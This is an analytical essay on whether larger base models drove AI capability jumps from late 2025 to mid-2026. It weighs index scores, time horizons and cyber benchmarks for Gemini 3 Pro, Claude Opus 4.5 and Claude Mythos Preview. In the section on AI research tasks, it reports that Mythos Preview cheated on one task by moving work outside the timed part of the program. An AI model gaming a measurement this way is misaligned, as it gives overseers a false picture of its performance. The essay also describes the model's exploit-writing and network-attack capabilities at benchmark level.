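Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of the Gemini project, credited improvements in both pretraining and post-training. He wrote on X that the jump in pretraining was drastic, and that the difference between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 was as big as any the team had seen. He did not say how much of the pretraining gain came from model size, and better data or a better architecture could have contributed.

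Google has not published Gemini 3 Pro's size. Nesov's memory argument implies several trillion total parameters. If the weights take up half of a Trillium domain's 8 TB of memory at one byte each, the limit is about four trillion parameters. This is an estimate of the largest model Google could serve efficiently, and Gemini 3 Pro may be smaller.

Gemini 3 Pro's pricing is consistent with the estimate but doesn't confirm it. Google charged $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, up from $1.25 and $10 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google could have added many total parameters without raising the price much, as long as the number active per token grew only slightly.

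Gemini 3 Pro did set an ECI record, at 153.4 in one edition of Epoch AI's scores, 2.9 points above GPT-5 Pro. Whether that gain looks fast depends on the model one starts from:

| Starting point | Days to Gemini 3 Pro | Actual gain | Expected gain at 14 to 15 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (7 October) | 42 | 2.9 | 1.6 to 1.7 |
| GPT-5 (7 August) | 103 | 3.4 | 4.0 to 4.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June version) | 166 | 7.3 | 6.4 to 6.8 |

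GPT-5 Pro had barely improved on GPT-5, so it makes a low starting point. A line fitted through all the records set by reasoning models up to GPT-5 Pro avoids having to choose a single starting point. The line predicts a score of 153.1 for the day Google released Gemini 3 Pro, and the model scored 153.1 in the edition that supplies those records. It scored 154.0 in an earlier edition from Epoch AI, which would still be well within the usual scatter around the line.

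Gemini 3 Pro was exactly on trend, even though Google's own staff found its pretraining gain exceptional. One possible explanation is that by late 2025 developers needed pretraining gains of this kind to keep up the pace that reasoning training alone had supported a year earlier. Nobody outside Google can test this with the ECI scores, because they haven't seen how Gemini 3's post-training performs on the older base.

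Two releases in December made the advantage of size look even smaller. Google's cheaper Gemini 3 Flash came within one to three points of Gemini 3 Pro, depending on the edition of the index, but Google may have distilled the larger model into it. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched Gemini 3 Pro 23 days after its release. According to Nesov, OpenAI still lacked the hardware to serve a flagship of several trillion parameters at the time. If he was right, a smaller base model did not stop OpenAI from keeping up.

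### Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November. It scored about 150 on the ECI, about three points below Gemini 3 Pro, but led on two tests of a different kind.

ARC Prize (2025) listed Claude Opus 4.5 as the best verified commercial model on ARC-AGI-2, with 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle. Grok 4 had scored 15.9% at a similar cost less than five months earlier. Even an increase this large would be roughly on trend if ARC-AGI-2 had the same steep slope as the original ARC-AGI in Epoch AI's index. Going from 16% to 38% would then take about 5.5 ECI points, and the trend rises by roughly that much in the 138 days between the two releases.

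METR's time horizon gave Opus 4.5 its best claim to a jump. In the table that METR published in January 2026, with a larger set of tasks, its horizon was 320 minutes, against 214 for GPT-5. That is 1.5 times as long after 109 days. METR reports three doubling times, depending on how far back the trend starts:

| Trend | Doubling time | Expected horizon for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | about 315 minutes |
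| Since 2023 | 131 days | about 380 minutes |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 500 minutes |

Opus 4.5 was on the long-run trend but below the two faster, recent ones. Its interval of 170 to 729 minutes included all three predictions. The fits for the faster trends also included Opus 4.5, so they aren't independent forecasts.

The results looked somewhat more impressive in December. On METR's older tasks, the horizon had risen from 138 minutes for GPT-5 to 289 for Opus 4.5, a factor of 2.1. The fastest trend on those tasks, which doubled every 109 days, predicted a factor of exactly two. Even by this more favorable measure, Opus 4.5 was on an already known trend, although Anthropic later chose the model as the breakpoint when it fitted a trend to its own releases.

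Opus 4.5 is a weaker test of base size than Grok 4 or Gemini 3 Pro. The argument that it has several trillion parameters is again based on memory, this time that of Amazon's Trainium systems, but Anthropic may have reached that size with an earlier model. Epoch AI speculates that Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, took about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, seven times GPT-4's compute, and thinks it could belong in the same class as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Opus 4 scored 143.0 on the ECI, below OpenAI's o3, which was released a month earlier.

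Anthropic also cut its prices by two-thirds, from $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Opus 4.1 to $5 and $25 for Opus 4.5. More efficient hardware or a smaller model could explain the cut. Without knowing whether Opus 4.5 had a larger base model than Opus 4.1, nobody could attribute the improvement to a larger base.

### What a forecaster could have concluded in December 2025

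By then, the strong form of the February forecast had done badly. In that form, reasoning training on a much larger base model would put a model six points above the ECI trend, but Grok 4 landed 2.5 points below the trend and Gemini 3 Pro landed on it. The scores were uncertain by two or three points, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected, but a six-point jump in Gemini 3 Pro would have been hard to miss.

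Research & Development World argued that scaling seemed to be reaching diminishing returns on reasoning benchmarks. It pointed to the delay of Grok 5 and to a leaderboard of user preferences on which as few as 10 rating points separated the top models. But a small gap between the top models is weak evidence of how fast the whole field is improving. The ECI was still rising at the faster pace it had kept since 2024, and Google's staff had just reported one of their largest gains from pretraining.

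The fairest forecast was that progress would continue at its recent rate, partly through larger base models, with some chance of a jump later. Grok 4's training compute was only about 24 times GPT-4's, well short of the hundredfold increase that used to separate GPT generations, and xAI had trained it on hardware poorly suited to its size. Nesov expected the Abilene data centre to make an increase of that size possible in 2026, with training runs of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4.

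## April 2026: how large the jump of Claude Mythos Preview was

The most direct test of the forecast came four months later, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model belonged to a new tier above Opus, previously Anthropic's largest line. On Anthropic's own index, it was about five months ahead of the company's earlier trend. Outsiders estimated its score on the public Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and found it only one or two months ahead of the industry's trend.

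### What Anthropic announced

Leaked documents had already described the model and, according to second-hand accounts, placed it in a tier called Capybara, larger and more capable than Opus. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes "a striking leap" over Claude Opus 4.6, which the company had released on 5 February. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February.

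Anthropic did not put the model on general sale, largely because it could find unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers and write working attacks on them. Instead, it gave access to partners that maintain important software, through Project Glasswing. In the system card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic wrote of a "step-change in cyber capabilities", which is a narrower claim than a step change in general capability.

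Anthropic has not disclosed Mythos Preview's parameter count or training compute. The figure of about ten trillion parameters is an outside guess, one version of which assumes that Opus has two trillion. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), also inferred that Mythos Preview was about five times larger than Opus, because it cost about five times as much to use. As with o1, price is weak evidence of size. But Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 came from the same developer within about two months, so they differ in fewer other ways than pairs such as Grok 4 and GPT-5.

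### How Anthropic measured the trend

Anthropic used the Anthropic ECI (AECI), its own version of Epoch AI's index. It uses the same formula but is fitted to different data, which cover about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of which are internal.

A single fit covers all the data, so public and internal tests share a scale. But few models have scores on both kinds of test, so the link between them is weak. Anthropic warns against comparing AECI scores directly with public ones. For example, Opus 4.6 scores 155.2 on the public index and about 152.5 on the AECI, according to *How good is Mythos?* (2026), an analysis in the newsletter Point Estimate.

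Mythos Preview's score is also less certain than those of earlier models, because most of the benchmarks are too easy for it. Anthropic estimated the uncertainty by repeating the fit 100 times, each with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and the error bars were large.

To find the trend, Anthropic took the best score for each of its own models across thinking settings and dropped every model that had not set a new company record. It then fitted two straight segments that meet at a chosen model, called the breakpoint, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. A slope ratio of 2 would mean that capability was rising twice as fast after the breakpoint. Anthropic tried three breakpoints, and the ratio ranged from 1.86 to about 4.3. Its chart gives these slopes for the two extremes:

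| Breakpoint | Earlier slope, points a year | Later slope, points a year | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Both rows include the same jump. The ratio is higher in the second row mainly because the later segment covers only two months. Suppose a new model is m months ahead of the old trend and appears t months after the breakpoint. Between those dates, capability has risen by t + m months' worth of ordinary progress in t months, so the ratio is

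(t + m) / t = 1 + m / t

If the model is five months ahead, the ratio is 3.5 with a breakpoint two months before the model, 2.1 with one 4.4 months before and 1.4 with one a year before. The first two gaps are those between Mythos Preview and the two models in the table. A single five-month jump can therefore produce ratios not far from Anthropic's without any lasting change in the rate of progress.

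A short window also makes the slope more sensitive to errors in the scores. If Mythos Preview's score were two points too high, the later slope would be too high by about 5 points a year with the Opus 4.5 breakpoint and about 12 with the Opus 4.6 breakpoint.

Anthropic was most concerned about the choice of benchmarks, because a different reasonable selection could raise or lower Mythos Preview's score. It removed groups of benchmarks and models to check that the ratio was fairly stable. It also rebuilt the index as of each earlier release, to see whether every new model looks like a break from the trend when it first appears. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview appeared to be above the earlier trend, but said it did not know whether the faster pace would continue in future models.

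### Opus 4.7 and the case for a level shift

Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic publicly released Claude Opus 4.7. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) noted that Anthropic conceded the new Opus was less capable than Mythos Preview. The system card for Opus 4.7 gives a more useful measure than the slope ratio. Anthropic fitted a straight line through its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 and found a rise of 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line, and Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above.

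Dividing 5.8 by 13.6 gives 0.43 years, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7 was less than one month ahead, which Anthropic described as within the trend's error bars. Mythos Preview counts as a step change on this index by the definition used here, because it was far outside the usual scatter of Anthropic's own models.

The two results together look like a level shift. If Anthropic's work in general had become two to four times faster, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too, but its result matched the earlier trend. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (2026), Mowshowitz therefore treated the gap between the two models as a rough measure of what Anthropic gained by moving to Mythos.

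This is only a partial test, because only later record-setting models can confirm a level shift, and Opus 4.7 set no record. Anthropic may also have finished most of its work on Opus 4.7 before Mythos Preview could speed up its research. If Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 partly on Mythos Preview's outputs, the Opus line might have fallen below trend without the larger model. Still, Opus 4.7 makes it unlikely that all of Anthropic's models had already begun to improve faster.

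When Anthropic later assessed Opus 4.8, it used 11 evaluations instead of the usual 25 and rescored the other models on the same set. Mythos Preview scored 158.3, Opus 4.8 scored 155.5 and Opus 4.7 scored 154.1. Mythos Preview therefore led Opus 4.7 by 4.2 points, close to the lead of about 4.5 implied by the earlier figures. The lead over Opus does not seem to depend on a few unusual tests among the 25, though Anthropic chose both sets.

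### Eight months of progress in two

A post on the forum LessWrong gave a higher estimate, that Anthropic had made about 8.6 months of progress in the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. This figure is the two months multiplied by the slope ratio of 4.28. It includes two months of progress that would have happened on the old trend, so it corresponds to a lead of 6.6 months.

The table compares several readings of the AECI on the same basis. The first row is based on the assumption that Opus 4.6 was on Anthropic's line.

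| Reading of the AECI | Months of progress since Opus 4.6 | Months that passed | Months ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single line in the Opus 4.7 system card | 7.1 | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| LessWrong post, from the slope ratio | 8.6 | 2.0 | 6.6 |
| LessWrong post, from the heights of the points on the chart | about 6 | 2.0 | about 4 |
| Todd | about 6 | 2.0 | about 4 |
| *How good is Mythos?* | 7 to 9 | 2.0 | 5 to 7 |

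The first row is the best guide because it uses all eight earlier record-setters and does not depend on a two-month slope. The LessWrong post also gives a reading of the chart that is well below the figure calculated from the slope ratio, and it describes the jump as probably an outlier.

All the estimates depend on the date assigned to the model. *How good is Mythos?* notes that other models are dated by their general release, while Mythos Preview is dated by its announcement. Four weeks after the announcement, Anthropic still hadn't released it to the public. Each month of delay would shorten the lead by a month, and OpenAI's o3 had come out almost four months after its announcement. On the other hand, Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview 19 days after the release of Opus 4.6. Comparable internal dates for the earlier models are not public, so nobody can redraw the whole trend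 using internal dates.

### The public index

Anthropic's trend line contains only its own models. Ramez Naam converted the AECI scores to Epoch AI's scale to compare Mythos Preview with other companies' models. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* (2026) recounts that Naam found the model broke Anthropic's trend but not the industry's. Claude models had been well below OpenAI's on the public index, and Mythos Preview moved them narrowly ahead.

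Epoch AI's published scores support the first half of that account. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* lists Opus 4.6 at 156 and Opus 4.7 at 157, while an OpenAI model released on 5 March scored 160. The second half is less certain, because Naam had to convert scores to place Mythos Preview on this scale. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, questioned whether the analysis was meaningful. At least one converted score, for the older Claude 3 Opus, did not match its public score.

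*How good is Mythos?* estimates the public score in three ways. The ranges are for the number of months ahead of the industry's trend.

| Method | Estimated ECI | Months ahead | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's formula, with the benchmarks that Anthropic reported | 160.4 | 1 | −1 to 3.7 |
| The same, with SWE-bench Pro in place of SWE-bench Verified and a few tests added | 161.5 | 2 | 0.3 to 4.5 |
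| Conversion from the AECI | 161 | 1.6 | −1 to 4 |

The three similar results don't independently confirm one another, because all the methods use scores that Anthropic supplied and the third starts from the disputed index. Todd adds that the converted figure of 161 is probably slightly too high. He was told that Anthropic had anchored its scale to a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet than the one Epoch AI uses.

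These estimates make it possible to break down the gain. If the industry's trend rose 14 points a year, they imply that it stood at about 159.2 when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and about 156.9 when it released Opus 4.6. Taking 161 as Mythos Preview's score and 155.2 as that of Opus 4.6, the gain was 5.8 public points, which divide as follows:

| Part of the gain from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | ECI points |
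|---|---|
| Two months of ordinary progress | 2.3 |
| Catching up with the industry's trend | 1.7 |
| Moving ahead of the industry's trend | 1.8 |

The total equals Anthropic's 5.8 by coincidence. Anthropic's figure is the distance above a trend line, so it excludes ordinary progress. The comparable figure here is the sum of the last two rows, 3.5 points, or about three months.

Two things explain why the public estimates look so much smaller. About 1.7 points of the gap come from comparing the model with the whole industry instead of with earlier Claude models. About another 2.3 come from differences between the benchmarks, assuming a point is about the same size on both indices. Todd's best guess is that the AECI contains more programming and long multi-step tasks, while harder mathematics has more influence on the public index at the top end. Anthropic may also have improved its models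 most on the tests it tracks every day, which would raise AECI scores without an equal gain elsewhere.

The industry comparison is the right way to tell whether the best available AI had suddenly become much more capable. A lead of one to two months is about 1.2 to 2.3 ECI points, which is close to the normal scatter of record-setting models. Comparing Mythos Preview with earlier Claude models is a better way to estimate what the move to a larger model achieved. Mowshowitz argues that Mythos Preview should have the same weaknesses on the ECI that held back those earlier models, so catching up was a break from Anthropic's trend. This is persuasive if the weaknesses persisted, but if Anthropic had corrected some of them, part of the catch-up would have nothing to do with size.

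### METR's time horizon

An independent measurement of Mythos Preview's time horizon could have helped settle how large the jump was, but METR's tasks were too short to give a precise one. In May, METR reported that an early version of the model had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, and cautioned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. According to Todd, the longest task takes a person about 30 hours.

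Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. If the best horizon had doubled every 89 days, the fastest trend that METR had reported in January, it would have reached about 19 hours by 7 April, or 17 if it had doubled every four months. A model exactly on either trend could therefore have received the same estimate of "at least 16 hours" as one far above it.

The higher numbers that circulated were extrapolations. Todd used the past relationship between METR's results and the AECI to predict about 40 hours, and the LessWrong post applied the 4.28 slope ratio to reach 87 hours. Both calculations take the size of the jump from Anthropic's index, so they cannot help confirm it. Todd thought the stricter 80% horizon would be more informative because he expected it to be only about six hours, well within the range of METR's tasks.

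### The British network-attack tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on simulated computer networks that a model has to break into step by step. In one of them, called The Last Ones, an attack on a corporate network takes 32 steps, and Anthropic cites an estimate that an expert would need more than 10 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had ever completed it.

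Counting only complete attacks makes the change look abrupt. Opus 4.6 had finished 16 of the 32 steps on average and 28 in its best attempt. If every step had the same independent chance of success, raising that chance from 90% to 96% would raise the chance of completing all 32 from about 3% to 27%. The real steps differ in difficulty and depend on one another, but a small improvement in reliability could still produce a first complete attack. *How good is Mythos?* finds that the model's average number of completed steps is only slightly above the trend, which is based on few data points.

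Scott Alexander, a blogger whom Mowshowitz quotes, made the same objection to the wider claim of a sudden leap in hacking. Scores on the Cybench benchmark had risen from 17% to 100% over eighteen months, and any steady improvement looks like a jump to someone who records only whether it has passed a threshold. Mowshowitz replied that the threshold is sometimes what matters. A partner defending a network has a new problem once a model can finish an attack by itself, even if models' hacking skill improved gradually.

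AISI's networks were also easier targets than many real ones, because they had no active defenders and models were not penalized for triggering security alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

### Two estimates of the gain in cyber skills

Estimates of Mythos Preview's lead in cybersecurity range from less than one month to seven months. *How good is Mythos?* pooled the public results in May and found a median lead of 0.75 months, with a 90th percentile of 2.6 months. The same method put OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released within weeks of Mythos Preview, 1.36 months ahead.

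In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks into a cyber version of the ECI. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The two intervals for Mythos Preview do not overlap much, and the estimates differ for three main reasons.

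First, some early evaluations used an internal checkpoint of the model that was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber skills, but the version that Anthropic gave to its partners in April was considerably stronger. No model had completed AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, when *How good is Mythos?* appeared. The April version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Epoch AI, while every other model failed all 10.

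The benchmarks also changed. The May analysis gave particular weight to CyberGym, in which a model has to reproduce known software flaws from short descriptions. It treated CyberGym as a test on which models could still improve, and found Mythos Preview almost exactly on trend. Epoch AI suspects that scores have little room left to rise, because some descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw and models can cause crashes through the wrong one.

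Harder tests of exploit development, which is the writing of working attacks on known flaws, appeared later. Anthropic's results for three of its models, all without safeguards, show how much the choice matters:

| | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, flaws reproduced | 73.1% | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| ExploitBench, abilities gained out of 16 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| Firefox test, full working exploits | 1.2% | 8.8% | 70.8% |

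Neither the first row, which shows a modest improvement, nor the last, which suggests a completely different model, is a good measure of the overall change. CyberGym leaves the best models little room to differ, and the Firefox test counts only complete exploits, so it has the same threshold problem as a complete network attack. ExploitBench gives credit for intermediate abilities, and Mythos Preview still scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 on it.

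Finally, the two analyses combine benchmarks differently. *How good is Mythos?* estimates the lead on each benchmark separately and takes the median. If a model were 0, 0.5, 1, 8 and 10 months ahead on five benchmarks, the median lead would be one month, even though the average would be almost four. Epoch AI instead fits one capability score to all the results, and says that large gains on four of its benchmarks account for much of the lead.

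Epoch AI's estimate is the better one for exploit development because it uses the model that Anthropic supplied and includes tests hard enough to measure it. Its wide interval fairly reflects how new those tests are. But the result does not cover all of cybersecurity. The early version was on trend on Microsoft's CTI-REALM, a defensive test in which models write rules for detecting intrusions.

The evidence on finding new flaws is mixed as well. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in free use of its models at the time, so much of that rise may come from more searching. In curl, a heavily checked open-source project, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems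 than the tools the project had used before.

### How broad the improvement was

Gary Marcus argued that Mythos Preview was "tuned to particular things" and was not a giant advance towards general intelligence. As an example, he said it was no better at biology than the previous model. Anthropic's results only partly support his claim about biology. Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.6 only slightly on a test of designing RNA sequences, but it scored 89% on questions about figures in biology papers, compared with 75% for Opus 4.6 and 77% for human experts. It also beat the later Opus 4.8 on seven of nine life-science evaluations.

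Outside Anthropic's index, the gains were uneven. *How good is Mythos?* compares the model with the trend on individual benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Mythos Preview's score | Position against the trend |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9% | about 10 months ahead |
| SWE-bench Pro | 77.8% | about 3 months ahead |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 56.8% | about 1.2 months ahead |
| OSWorld, a test of operating a computer | – | on trend |

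The first result is much less impressive than it looks. OpenAI had audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found about 82 of them (59%) faulty. A model that scores 93.9% fails only about 30 problems, so it must have passed at least 51 of the faulty ones. Memorised answers or lucky guesses at what the tests wanted could explain those passes better than superior programming.

SWE-bench Pro is a separate set of problems and stronger evidence, but Anthropic's detector rated memorisation as more likely there than on SWE-bench Verified. Either the newer test had also leaked into the training data, or the detector is unreliable. Removing SWE-bench Pro lowers the higher of the public ECI estimates by 0.9 points, which is at most half to three quarters of a month of lead.

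Anthropic's tests of AI research tasks do not depend on public problems. They also include Opus 4.5, so they show whether the latest step was unusually large:

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up the training of a language model | 16.5 times | 34.0 times | 51.9 times |
| Reinforcement learning for a four-legged robot, best score | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 |
| Writing a compiler, complex tests passed | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% |
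| Forecasting time series, error (lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 |

On the first task, Opus 4.6 doubled its predecessor's result, and Mythos Preview's result was only 1.5 times that of Opus 4.6. On the other three, Opus 4.6 barely improved or got worse, which is partly why Mythos Preview's gain stands out. Anthropic excluded some attempts in which Mythos Preview cheated. In one, it moved the work outside the timed part of the program.

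An outside group also gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem. The model rediscovered four of the problem's five main insights, while Opus 4.6 found two. The testers considered this a significant improvement but noted that the problem was unusually easy to check and that Mythos Preview often overrated its own ideas.

The improvement was therefore general, but its size varied greatly. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend in exploit development and, on the less compromised programming benchmark, about three months ahead. On exam questions and computer use, it was about as good as the industry's trend predicted the best model would be. The three-month and five-month leads over earlier Claude models are averages over abilities like these, so they depend on how many tests of each kind an index contains.

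If Mythos Preview was about five times larger than Opus, its lead over Anthropic's earlier models is also not far from what ordinary scaling would predict. Based on the Llama 3.1 models, a fivefold increase in pretraining compute would add about 3 to 7 ECI points, and Mythos Preview was 3.5 and 5.8 points above Anthropic's old trend on the two indices. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much compute increased, so the match may be a coincidence. But reasoning training need not have worked much better on the larger base to produce a jump of this size.

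## April to June 2026: GPT-5.5 and the dispute over the cause of the jump

Commentators explained Mythos Preview's gain in at least four ways: a larger pretraining run, reinforcement learning aimed at hacking, research advances that Anthropic would not describe, and hardware that made such a large model practical to train. The explanations overlap, but they have different implications for which skills should have improved most and who else could repeat the jump. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. It reportedly also had a new base model, but it improved on its predecessor by much less than Mythos Preview had.

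### A larger pretraining run

Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who expected the progress in Anthropic's and OpenAI's new models to be "substantially driven by scaling up and/or improving pretraining". Based on Anthropic's total compute, he guessed that the company had used about 10²⁷ FLOP to train Mythos Preview. That would be twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 and about seven times Epoch's speculative figure for Claude Opus 4.

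If Opus 4.6 still had a base like Opus 4's, the Llama 3.1 comparisons suggest that a sevenfold increase would add roughly 4 to 9 ECI points, which could account for the whole jump. But Greenblatt was guessing at a budget, and Anthropic has not disclosed what it spent on either model.

Forecasting AI Futures notes that 10²⁷ FLOP is roughly what Epoch AI's long-run trend in training compute predicted, so a run of that size would have been normal for the industry, though it may have been large for Anthropic. If Anthropic's compute then returned to its own trend, its progress would slow again.

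Mowshowitz thought the jump was what one should expect from a larger model. Mythos Preview was larger than the Claude models used to draw the trend line and benefited from two more months of general progress, so it belonged above that line. Once he allowed for both, he saw no break in the trend. He thought the real change was that developers could make good use of larger models again.

### Reinforcement learning aimed at hacking

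Beren Millidge, a researcher who works on training smaller models, agreed that Mythos Preview was probably much larger than earlier models, at 10 to 20 trillion parameters. He argued that the extra pretraining brought only broad, modest gains, and that the sharp rise in hacking ability came from reinforcement learning on cyberattacks. He called this highly speculative and said he had no inside information.

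Millidge argues that hacking is well suited to reasoning training. A program can easily check whether an attack succeeded, and models can practise on a vast supply of freely available software. Anthropic already had isolated test machines that it used to train models on programming. It had also been testing its models' hacking skills for safety reasons, and he suspected that it could turn those tests into training tasks with little extra work.

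Millidge thought Anthropic's earlier work on programming had made its models good enough to succeed at some attacks, which gave the training something to reward. He believed that current models have much unused capacity, and that sudden gains in one skill usually come from focused training. Performance in mathematics contests and on long programming tasks had improved that way the year before.

Anthropic described the origin of the skills differently. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a general-purpose model that "performs strongly across the board" but is strikingly good at security. In a summary published under the same title, ypyl (2026) attributes the hacking skills to general improvements in understanding code and reasoning rather than to targeted training.

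If that is accurate, Millidge was wrong about the specific training tasks. He could still be right that reinforcement learning caused most of the gain, because Anthropic may have used it to produce those general improvements in programming and reasoning.

### The advances that Anthropic would not describe

In its system card, Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to "specific human research advances". It interviewed the people involved and gave outside reviewers further detail, but did not describe the advances publicly because it considered them sensitive.

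Anthropic made this statement to address whether AI assistance had caused the steeper trend, because its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI compresses two years of progress into one. It concluded that people had made the advances with little help from the weaker models then available. That does not establish what they discovered. It could have been a better way to pretrain, a more efficient form of reinforcement learning, or a method that made a model of this size trainable at all. Mowshowitz assumed something like the last of these.

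The statement is hard to test, but Opus 4.7's return to the old trend suggests that either the advances mainly helped larger models or Anthropic made them too late to use in Opus 4.7.

Mythos Preview could have sped up later progress by helping researchers. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as without AI. The company calculated that overall progress would still be less than twice as fast, because researchers also need compute to test their ideas. It thought that doubling the rate of progress would take about a 40-fold productivity gain, roughly ten times what the staff estimated. Greenblatt estimated that a real fourfold speedup of the staff's work would already make progress 1.75 times as fast. The two estimates differ greatly on how soon AI assistance could cause a lasting acceleration, but neither attributes the April jump to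 it.

### New hardware

The memory argument about GPT-4.5 also applies to Mythos Preview. Millidge thought that Nvidia's Blackwell, Amazon's Trainium 3 and Google's seventh-generation TPU had made models of more than ten trillion parameters practical to train and serve.

This explains the timing of the jump but not its size. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. By the same reasoning, Nesov expected those prices to fall to about $10 and $50 by the end of 2026, as developers installed more of the new systems.

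The explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Skills that should improve most | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Larger pretraining run | Nearly all, including factual knowledge | Another jump with each much larger base |
| Reinforcement learning on hacking | Hacking and related programming | Similar hacking skill in models with smaller bases |
| Undisclosed research advances | Unknown | Gains in smaller Claude models, unless the advances need a large base |
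| New hardware | None in particular | Very large reasoning models from each developer as its systems arrive |

### Which skills improved

The benchmark scores in Anthropic's system card show how widely the gains spread. Raw score differences are misleading because a model that already scores 91% has little room to improve, so the last column shows the share of Opus 4.6's failures that Mythos Preview eliminated.

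| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Failures eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO 2026, mathematical proofs | 42.3% | 97.6% | 96% |
| GraphWalks, following links in a very long text | 38.7% | 80.0% | 67% |
| SWE-bench Pro, fixing software | 53.4% | 77.8% | 52% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro, finding items on a screen | 57.7% | 79.5% | 52% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, command-line work | 65.4% | 82.0% | 48% |
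| CyberGym, reproducing software flaws | 67% | 83% | 48% |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 91.3% | 94.5% | 37% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 40.0% | 56.8% | 28% |
| OSWorld, operating a computer | 72.7% | 79.6% | 25% |
| BrowseComp, finding facts online | 83.7% | 86.9% | 20% |
| MMMLU, academic subjects in 14 languages | 91.1% | 92.7% | 18% |

Every score rose, as expected from a better base model. Some of the larger gains, such as in finding small items on a screen, are unrelated to hacking. Mowshowitz also mentions a huge jump on AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge and penalises wrong guesses. GPT-4.5's larger base model had brought a similar gain in factual knowledge.

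The two largest gains are weaker evidence that model size caused the jump than they look. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which Nesov thought was smaller than Opus 4.6, had already scored 95.2% on the same mathematics exam. So a developer could reach that level without a model as large as Mythos Preview, and Anthropic may just have improved its training on proofs. For GraphWalks, Millidge suspected that Anthropic had trained the model on similar artificial tasks to improve its handling of long texts.

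Longer thinking can't explain the whole improvement either. On BrowseComp, Mythos Preview scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 while using about a fifth as many tokens. Mowshowitz noted that the work still cost about the same, because each token was five times as expensive.

The jump in hacking ability appeared mainly when a model had to build a complete attack. In Anthropic's Firefox test, a model starts from 50 groups of crashes and must write a working exploit. Almost all of Mythos Preview's successes used the same two bugs. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 seemed to recognise that those bugs were promising but could not turn them into exploits, and it did better when Anthropic removed them from the test.

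Either a general gain in programming or practice at writing exploits could have enabled Mythos Preview to overcome that obstacle. The scores do contradict a simple version of Millidge's account, in which hacking and programming improved a lot and everything else improved a little. They are compatible with a larger base model improving almost everything and focused training adding further gains in a few areas.

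### Could open models match the hacking skills?

Millidge thought that the scarce ingredients were Anthropic's training tasks and example solutions, and that other developers could recreate them without enormous amounts of compute. He expected existing open-weight base models, which anyone can download, to reach similar hacking skill with similar training, probably within a year. Mowshowitz guessed that open models would take one to two years and OpenAI only months.

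*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AISI in July, estimated that open models lagged closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on longer attacks against simulated networks. The best open model tested was GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June. It was about as good as February's Opus 4.6 on the short tasks, but matched only Opus 4.5, from the previous November, on the network attacks.

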